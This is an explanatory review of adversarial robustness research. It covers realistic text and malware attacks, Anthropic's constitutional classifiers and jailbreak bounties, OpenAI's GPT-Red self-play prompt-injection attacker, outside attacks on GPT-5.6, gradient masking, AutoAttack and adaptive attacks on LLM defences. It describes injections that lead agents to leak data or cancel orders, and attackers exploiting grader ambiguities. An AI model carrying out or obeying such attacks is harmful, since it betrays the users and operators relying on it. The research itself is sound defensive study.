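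By their definition, a realistic attack obeys the rules of its domain, so it could exist and work outside the laboratory. Altered malware must still run and do harm, and altered text must keep its meaning and grammar without looking suspicious. For example, a traffic classifier might read the number of connections, the total bytes sent and the bytes per connection. An attack that changes only one of these numbers is unrealistic, because no real traffic could have that combination.

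Unrealistic attacks are much faster to make. For malware, an unrealistic attack took 0.002 seconds and a realistic one took 45 seconds, partly because the researchers had to run each altered program in an isolated environment to check that it still worked.

For each domain, the researchers trained one classifier on unrealistic attacks and another on realistic ones, then tested both against realistic attacks. For text, the realistic attacks came from TextFooler and the unrealistic ones from a program that misspells words. For malware and traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attacks came from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes a classifier's numerical inputs in the direction that increases its error. The table gives the accuracy under realistic attack.

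| Task | No attacks in training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic attacks fully protected botnet detectors against realistic ones, partly protected text classifiers, and gave malware detectors essentially no protection. The botnet result held on the Neris dataset and two others. For text and malware, training on up to four times as many unrealistic attacks did not help.

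The malware experiment also included a method that generated attacks that followed all the rules the researchers could write down. After training on these attacks, accuracy was 75.8%, slightly lower than before. Following the known rules is therefore not enough if the attacks differ from real ones in other ways.

To explain the results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the two kinds of attack made. They measured whether the changes pointed in the same direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They also measured how far each attack moved an example, which they call its aggressiveness:

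$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here x is the original example, x̂ is the attacked version, and x^nn is the nearest example that the classifier correctly places in the class the attacker wants. D is the distance between two examples.

For malware, the cosine similarity between realistic and unrealistic attacks was 0.39. The realistic attacks had an average aggressiveness of 42, compared with 0.02 for PGD, and they changed features that the rule-following method did not change. For botnets, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both kinds of attack relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so a classifier that learned to withstand one would also withstand the other.

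The explanation fits malware and botnets better than text. Realistic and unrealistic text attacks had similar directions (a similarity of about 0.9) and were similarly aggressive, yet the unrealistic ones gave much less protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to a difference in variety, since TextFooler's attacks were more spread out in the classifier's internal representation. The classifiers and training procedures also differed across the three domains, so the type of attack may not be the only reason the results differ.

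They conclude that if unrealistic attacks don't help in small numbers, they never will. That may be true of the attacks they tested, but it is not a safe rule for generated attacks in general, because direct imitation improved accuracy on round 2 of ANLI with 100,000 examples but not with 10,000.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also use "realistic" in a narrow sense. They count TextFooler as realistic because its text is usually grammatical and keeps the original meaning, though real attackers might not choose such an attack. Training on its output protected against TextFooler itself and another word-swapping program, but Sinha and colleagues found that it did not protect against attacks by people.

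Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that training on TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most about three points, so the collapse that Sinha and colleagues saw is not inevitable. One possible explanation for the difference is that swapping one word changes whether a statement follows from a passage more often than it changes whether a film review is favourable.

### Guarding language models with generated jailbreaks

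In a larger and more recent test, Anthropic trained classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main aim was to block universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject. These are especially dangerous because a person without expertise would need help with many steps.

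Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, produced the training data as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Language models and other programs varied these through translation, paraphrase and the styles of known jailbreaks.
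4. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreak methods and wrote new attacks.

They added harmless text to limit false alarms, then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies as the model writes them. The generator drew on descriptions of human attackers' methods, whereas Sinha and colleagues used thousands of examples.

In the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

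But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to deploy. A classifier that refuses that many requests should be hard to get past, whatever it learned from its training data.

An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. It also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. This version was tested only against automated attacks, some of which used methods left out of the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, and no single method got the model to answer all ten questions.

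The researchers also replayed a sample of the human attacks on the prototype. These succeeded 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone and 0.5% of the time with the prototype's classifiers added. Improved classifiers did even better, but the attackers had not targeted them, so this comparison has the same weakness as the later ANLI rounds. Sharma and colleagues say the comparison may not be fully representative.

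People broke through defenses that had stopped the automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

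The conditions were easier for attackers than real ones would be. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports further human testing of the previous design and of three newer ones. The main change was to judge each reply together with the request that led to it. The production version first screens conversations with a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity and uses very little compute, then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more.

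In the table, a high-risk failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal jailbreak is an attack that got it to answer all eight.

| Design | Human attempts | High-risk failures | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
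| Request and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack and needed 3.5% of the previous generation's extra computation. The refusal figures are upper limits on the share of requests wrongly refused, since some refused requests may have been harmful.

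Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the previous design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the newest changes.

The evidence that the production version is harder to break is also weaker than the table suggests. If it were no better than the previous generation, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk failures in 198,000 attempts, and there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Universal jailbreaks may also exist where the table shows zero. Experts outside the paid programme found some for the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

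It is hard to say how much of the protection comes from generated data. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more of it caught more attacks, but they measured this with automated attacks. Neither they nor Cunningham and colleagues compared the classifiers with others trained on human attacks instead. Cunningham and colleagues also seem to have included some human attacks in their training data, because they tested part of their system only on attacks from people "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training". The improvements they tested were mainly to how the classifiers work, not to how the training attacks were generated.

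## What does training an attacker and a defender together establish?

Training an attacker and a defender together can make the defender very hard for that attacker to break. The evidence is mixed on whether the defender then withstands other attackers. OpenAI used an attack generator called GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 is much more robust than earlier models, even in settings that its robustness training left out. But outside researchers trained a far smaller attacker that broke Luna, one of the three sizes of GPT-5.6, in 94% of test cases within ten tries.

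### How GPT-Red learns

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train on the same contests. OpenAI describes each round as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where outside text could enter the task and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
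3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks give GPT-Red no reward if the attack breaks the rules.
5. The defender carries out the task with the final attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward for reaching its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

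Requiring the defender to finish its task matters because a model that refused all work would be impossible to hijack, but also useless.

The checks in step 4 keep GPT-Red within its threat model. Without them, it could win by changing something a real attacker couldn't access. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The checks also reject jailbreak attacks that already contain the forbidden content, since the defender's reply would add nothing new.

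Some flawed attacks still got through. OpenAI reports that its attackers commonly exploited ambiguities in the instructions or grading code, so the grader could record a failure when the defender had arguably done nothing wrong. This is the wrong-label problem again, and self-play can make it worse by rewarding the attacker for finding such cases. OpenAI uses a collection of these attacks as one of its robustness tests, so some failures on that test may not be real.

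### Why both models have to learn

An attacker learns little from a defender that it always beats or never beats. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, put this into a formula for a common training method, in which the attacker makes K attempts at the same task and learns from the difference between those that worked and those that failed. If each attempt works with probability s, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

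$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

If an attacker has a 20% success rate, the chance that ten independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 89%. The chance is only 1% if the success rate is 0.1% or 99.9%. Self-play can keep the success rate in the range where mixed results are likely, because the defender improves whenever the attacker starts winning too easily.

OpenAI tested the benefit in a smaller experiment that trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks first, and a model that learned by self-play. The defenders in self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Later versions of the self-play attacker were also better at beating nearly every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old methods as it learned new ones.

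The defenders' scores come from OpenAI's tests of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes an ordinary message that tries to override higher-priority instructions. Most of those tests use attacks from OpenAI's own trained attackers, which probably favours defenders that trained against a similar attacker.

### Why one defender leads to repetitive attacks

When OpenAI ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. If one method reliably beats the only defender, the attacker gains nothing by finding another. When OpenAI added defenders that were robust to different attacks, one method was no longer enough, and the attacker had to find each defender's particular weakness.

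In one run, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on them, which suggests that the attacker had tailored its methods to individual defenders. The defenders were fixed, so the variety came from having several of them, not from their learning. The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied is weaker, since OpenAI bases it on reading the attacks and gives no measurement.

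Other studies disagree about whether a defender that keeps learning is enough to keep attacks varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model played both attacker and defender. Its attacks stayed varied, while those of an attacker trained alone converged on a few patterns. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) updated an attacker and a defender in turn. Their defenders became competitively safe, but the variety of the attacks tended to collapse.

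*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) may help reconcile these results. Updating the defender delayed the attacks' loss of variety, but by the 24th round of training they were about as narrow as without the updates. A shorter experiment could therefore show variety that would not have lasted.

### Testing GPT-5.6 at increasing distance from GPT-Red

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against indirect injections, which are placed in outside material such as web pages and emails. The table orders the tests by how much they differ from the attacks used in training.

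| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks kept out of training | GPT-Red | Withstood over 50%, and up to 89%, across these tests and those in the next row |
| Datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | Apparently GPT-Red | Included in the range above |
| Repeat of a 2025 red-teaming challenge | GPT-Red, revising its attacks against GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
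| Human attacks from the same challenge | People attacking older models | Withstood 100%, after correction of one grading error |

OpenAI's test closest to training used a set of GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI measured how often each attack worked on a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. A good score shows that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise its training attacks. But versions of the same idea could appear in both halves, so a good score is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 can resist unfamiliar kinds of attack.

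OpenAI also held out one dataset from the robustness training in each area, such as web search, and held out all of agentic coding, where the model works on software using files and tools. Tests on this held-out data show whether resistance learned on some tasks carries over to others, but not whether it carries over to other attackers if GPT-Red wrote the attacks. OpenAI notes that grading errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

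The repeat of the 2025 challenge used scenarios that neither GPT-Red nor GPT-5.6 had trained on, and GPT-Red could test each attack on GPT-5.6 before submitting it. The low success rate is good evidence that GPT-Red can no longer break the model easily. But the rate is per attempt, so repeated attempts could break a much larger share of scenarios. In deployment, attackers would also face safeguards outside the model, which OpenAI left out of this test.

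Only the replayed human attacks came from a source other than OpenAI's generator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge that produced them, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and 8,648 succeeded. Nobody wrote these attacks against GPT-5.6, so the replay shows that it resists attacks that worked on older models but doesn't show what a person could achieve by attacking it directly.

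The replayed attacks are also an easy test for a robust model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, only 2.5% worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had also been in the challenge. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Many attacks failed even when replayed against the model they had originally broken. A score of 100% is therefore only slightly better than the 97.5% that another company's model had achieved in 2025 without GPT-Red.

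The grading correction could only raise the score. OpenAI had a person inspect the one attack that the grader counted as a success, but reports no similar check of the attacks that the grader counted as failures.

GPT-5.6 scores higher against attacks that are less like GPT-Red's, but this doesn't mean it is more robust to unfamiliar attacks, because OpenAI chose the attacks most like GPT-Red's for their strength, while the human attacks were old and fixed.

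A model can also score perfectly on old attacks and still have serious weaknesses. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 1.000 on known injections delivered through connected services such as email, yet GPT-Red reliably broke GPT-5.5. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that replayed injections worked against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks, while attacks adapted to it over as many as 64 attempts worked on 65%. The connected-services test no longer separates recent models, since all three sizes of GPT-5.6 score at least 0.999 on it. OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that Sol scored 1.000 again at its lowest reasoning setting.

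Most of the evidence on direct injections comes from GPT-Red or closely related attackers. Five of the six benchmarks contain attacks from OpenAI's automated attackers, and the sixth, TensorTrust, comes from an online game in which people attacked language models. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six. In one hard category from OpenAI's attackers, GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. In its announcement, OpenAI also reports that Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

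### How much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red?

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its exposure to GPT-Red. A cleaner test would train two copies of GPT-5.6, one with the generated attacks and one without, and compare them. The self-play experiment on a smaller defender comes closest to this, but it doesn't measure GPT-Red's effect on GPT-5.6.

It is also unclear when the generated attacks started to contribute. The paper says OpenAI used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training starting with GPT-5.2, while the announcement says it started with GPT-5.3. The score on the connected-services test rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2. If the announcement is right, most of the improvement on that test came before OpenAI trained on any GPT-Red attacks.

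A model could also become harder to attack by refusing more legitimate work. OpenAI says that it tested for unnecessary refusals and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it gives no refusal rates. The claim is plausible because the defender would lose its reward for refusing legitimate work, but outsiders would need those rates to check it.

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, on attacks spread over several messages and on attacks using images. OpenAI plans to expand training on all three. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Sol resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did, so the large improvement against prompt injection doesn't seem to have extended to jailbreaks. The jailbreak test uses attacks spread over several messages, and OpenAI describes its results as provisional.

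### GPT-Red and human attackers

GPT-Red is a strong attacker outside its training environments. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order, against the real agent. In ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

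These results support using GPT-Red to find weaknesses and to make training data. They provide less evidence about GPT-5.6, because an attacker can generalise well even if its defender doesn't.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on the 2025 challenge, compared with 13% for humans. The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded in the original challenge, because Dziemian and colleagues found that the lowest such share for any model was 35%, for Claude Opus 4.5. In its paper, OpenAI calls the measure an average attack success rate, so the 13% may be the average success rate of individual human attacks in its own copy of the challenge.

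If so, the comparison is uneven, because GPT-Red could test and revise its attack for every scenario. People in the challenge could also revise their attacks, but they chose which models and scenarios to work on, and they had less time with GPT-5.1 because it was added partway through.

The ability to test attacks explains part of GPT-Red's advantage. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without access to the defender, and much better when it could test its attacks. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not find.

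GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, the model just before GPT-5.6, so the attacker and the defender could share blind spots, as Perez and colleagues' Gopher models might have. OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red would not reveal these shared blind spots.

### Tests by outsiders

Yin and colleagues built an attacker from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to target GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Training it directly against either one failed because none of its attacks succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They then trained it in stages, first against the weaker GPT-5-nano, then Luna, and finally Terra. They tested the trained attacker on 560 indirect injection cases, with ten attempts at each.

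| Target | Single attempts that succeeded | Cases broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The test cases included the type of task used in training and two others. The attacker also did well on those two, breaking 88% and 97% of cases against Luna, and 32% and 45% against Terra. It also broke 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a newer model it had never trained against.

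OpenAI's published scores did not suggest such a large gap between Luna and Terra. On the system card's harder injection test, which covers search and function calling, OpenAI reports 0.897 for Luna, 0.946 for Terra and 0.910 for Sol. That test used already known attacks, whereas Yin and colleagues trained theirs against the models.

Neither result is for Sol, the flagship model and the one the announcement's figures apply to. Sol may be more robust than the smaller models, but its system-card score is between Luna's and Terra's, so that score gives no reason to assume it is.

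Sol is more vulnerable to injections that aim for an error close to its current task than to those that try to make it do a fixed, unrelated task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares the two on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. Within three tries, the unrelated goals succeeded against Sol in 2.3% of cases and the nearby errors in 32.4%. When the nearby error also had to be harmful, the rate was 5.7%.

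OpenAI's examples of GPT-Red's training goals, such as stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files, are closer to the unrelated goals than to the nearby errors. This may partly explain why Sol did worse on nearby errors, although other models did too. The choice of goal also affects how Sol compares with other models. Claude Opus 5 was only slightly more robust than Sol on unrelated goals, failing in 1.5% of cases, but far more robust on nearby errors, failing in 7.5%.

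## Does a generator's failure to break a model show that the model is robust?

A generator's failure to break a model doesn't show that the model is robust, because however many attacks fail, a different one may succeed. When researchers retested published image classifiers with stronger attacks, robust accuracy almost always fell, in one case from 64% to zero. Generators are still useful for quickly checking whether a new version of a model is worse than the last.

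### What a failed search leaves open

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does. For an image classifier, the true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. An attack tries only some of those changes, so

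$$\text{accuracy under any one attack} \;\ge\; \text{true robust accuracy}$$

A failed search therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. Researchers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them works. As long as the attacks stay within the threat model and don't change an image's correct label, the measured accuracy can't fall below the model's true robust accuracy.

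A model can be very vulnerable even when a generator fails to break it. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker directly against GPT-5.6 Luna, none of its attacks succeeded. When they trained it on a weaker model first, it succeeded on 94% of test cases against Luna.

### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose a generator produces n independent attacks and none of them works. If the model's true failure rate on this generator's attacks is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give such a result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

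$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 failed attacks, the researcher can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%.

Even if a generator breaks a model in only 0.1% of tries, the model has little protection against a persistent attacker. Someone with the same generator would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000.

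The attacks also have to be independent. Suppose a researcher makes 3,000 attacks by combining 30 attack texts with 100 harmful requests, and each text works on either all the requests or none. The test then has only 30 independent results, so the upper bound is about 10%.

The larger problem is that the bound applies only to the distribution the generator samples from, while a real attacker can search outside it. Consider a simple classifier that adds up the 784 pixels of a digit image, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the weights are all the same size, the attacker may move each pixel up or down by ε, and the classifier fails once the sum shifts by half the maximum possible amount. An attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel in the harmful direction and succeed every time. A generator that chooses each direction at random would succeed less than once in 10⁴² tries, because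 most of its changes cancel out, so it would almost certainly fail 3,000 times in a row.

### AdvGAN and the attacks that followed it

AdvGAN, the early attack generator for images, once came first in *mnist challenge*, a public contest run by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They released the training code for a digit classifier that they had adversarially trained, but kept its weights secret. Other researchers could submit altered copies of the 10,000 test images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

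AdvGAN reduced the classifier's accuracy to 92.76%, the lowest of any entry. But the contest closed on 15 October 2017, three weeks after AdvGAN's entry, so other researchers had little time to beat it. Madry and colleagues then released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for attackers with full access. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng et al.) was among the entries that led it for a time. The table shows some of the results, including several for PGD, a step-by-step gradient attack.

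| Attack | Date | Access to weights | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD against three similar networks | July 2017 | No | 93.54% |
| AdvGAN | September 2017 | No | 92.76% |
| PGD, one run | November 2017 | Yes | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 random restarts | November 2017 | Yes | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | January 2019 | Yes | 88.56% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | Yes | 88.00% |

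The classifier made 724 mistakes on AdvGAN's images and 1,200 under the best later attack. Anyone who treated AdvGAN's result as a measure of the classifier's true robustness would have missed at least 476 vulnerable images.

The later attackers could see the weights, so the comparison doesn't show that generators are weaker than searches. On a companion network with public weights, Xiao and colleagues used AdvGAN to reduce accuracy to 88.93%, close to the best results on the second leaderboard. Computation also matters, since running PGD from 50 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points.

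In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues showed that a generator's success can depend heavily on feedback from its target. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier without using its weights. Instead, they trained a copy to imitate the classifier's outputs, then trained AdvGAN against the copy. When they trained the copy only on ordinary images, 10.3% of the attacks fooled the original classifier. When they kept updating the copy with the original's outputs on AdvGAN's attacks, 78.5% did. The first rate was low because the copy was poor, so it was not evidence that the classifier was robust.

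### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the defence hides the signal that guides it. Attacks such as PGD rely on the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can do this:

- It can include a step with no usable derivative. If a defence rounds pixel values, for example, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero.
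- It can make random changes to the image or the network, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- It can pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each of these. They replaced steps that had no derivative with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, averaged gradients over many random runs, and reformulated the problem to avoid long chains of computation. These are adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test.

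They then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences were robust against attackers with full access. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the two that did not, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Masking can arise without any special defensive step. A classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. For the usual training loss L and correct class y, the gradient is

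$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, the probabilities of the other classes are close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. With two classes and a lead of 10 in the scores, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying both scores by 20 reduces that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The classifier gives the same answers and is no more robust, but an attack that uses this gradient no longer works.

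Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. A gradient attack using the standard loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. An attack using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%. The masking had not misled the classifier's developers, who had reported 43.17%.

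Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with full access.
- Attacks fail on some images even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes does not make attacks more successful.

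One classifier in Croce and Hein's tests showed a similar sign. One of their gradient-based attacks failed on every image, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while an attack that used no gradients reduced it to 20.44%. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, because some cases of masking show none of the five signs.

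Learned generators can have the same problem. AdvGAN learns from its target's gradients, so masking can prevent it from learning.

### How far stronger attacks lowered published figures

Croce and Hein created AutoAttack because researchers were often testing their own defences with badly tuned attacks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

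Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic classifiers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and by more than 30 points for eight of those 13. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with a version of PGD that needed much more computation.

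Weak attacks have also produced wrong rankings of defences. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, far above the 47.0% reported for basic adversarial training. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the newer defence scored 26.9% and basic adversarial training scored 44.0%.

Using several different attacks was important because almost any single attack can fail badly on some defence. On one classifier, one version of PGD left accuracy at 89.48%, while the other reduced it to zero.

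Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. A mathematical proof can guarantee robustness, which an attack can't do. The developers of one digit classifier had proved that it labels at least 93.32% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.3 per pixel. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. In 2020, however, classifiers with such proofs were still much less robust on CIFAR-10 than adversarially trained ones when attackers could make large changes.

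### Diffusion models as a defence

AutoAttack itself overstated the robustness of purification defences, which use a diffusion model to clean images. Earlier work used diffusion models to supply extra training images, but purification runs the model on every image the defence receives. It adds noise to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise step by step, and then classifies the result. The process is random and has many steps, so it can mask gradients. Computing the exact gradient through all the steps also takes a lot of memory.

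Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, estimated the gradient with a cleaning process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They used this estimate in a 200-step PGD attack, averaging it over 20 random runs at each step. The table gives the accuracy of one purification defence, DiffPure, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
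|---|---|
| Attack that approximates the gradient of the cleaning process | 81.45% |
| PGD, with the gradient method DiffPure's developers used | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, with Lee and Kim's gradient method | 63.60% |
| PGD, with Lee and Kim's gradient method | 46.84% |

The defence was the same in every row, but its measured robustness varied by almost 35 points depending on the attack. Measured robustness also fell from 75.59% to 24.06% for GDMP, another diffusion defence, and from 47.18% to zero for a purification defence that did not use a diffusion model.

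*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar retest of DiffPure that computed the gradient through the full process. Robust accuracy was 45.8%, or 41.2% for a version that removes the noise without adding randomness. The first figure is close to Lee and Kim's, which suggests that their shortcut did not weaken the attack much. But both are upper bounds that a stronger attack could lower.

The choice of attack can also change which kind of defence looks better. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that purification did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with averaged gradients. A fair comparison would use each defence's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

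### Why human and automated attackers are hard to compare

Adaptive attacks have also broken defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used them to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

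One of their results shows that the 3/n rule can reveal little about an adaptive attacker. A fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini on 80 agent tasks, so by the rule, the failure rate for that kind of attack should be below about 4%. But an automated search that adapted its attacks to the model succeeded on 75% of the tasks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked language models for $20,000 in prizes. They explain in an appendix that people are hard to compare with automated attackers because human skill varies greatly, and most attempts in an open competition may come from beginners or from participants who submit repeatedly with little thought. The average success rate therefore understates what a skilled person can do.

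A program can also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person in the same time, so it may need many more attempts for its first success and still finish sooner. Whether people or programs look better can therefore depend on whether researchers count attempts or measure time.

The competition's figures show that the success rate per attempt can be misleading. When people attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector called PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with the detector in place. A detector that blocks suspicious text shouldn't make a model easier to fool, so the increase probably reflects who took part and how they attacked. Participants also earned more points for shorter attacks, so anyone who had found a successful attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which would raise the success rate per submission.

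To make a fairer comparison, Nasr and colleagues looked at 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search had attacked. The search broke 69% of them, using up to 800 queries on each. The human attackers collectively broke all 29, including the roughly nine that the search had not. A developer who relied on the search alone would have wrongly counted those nine as secure.

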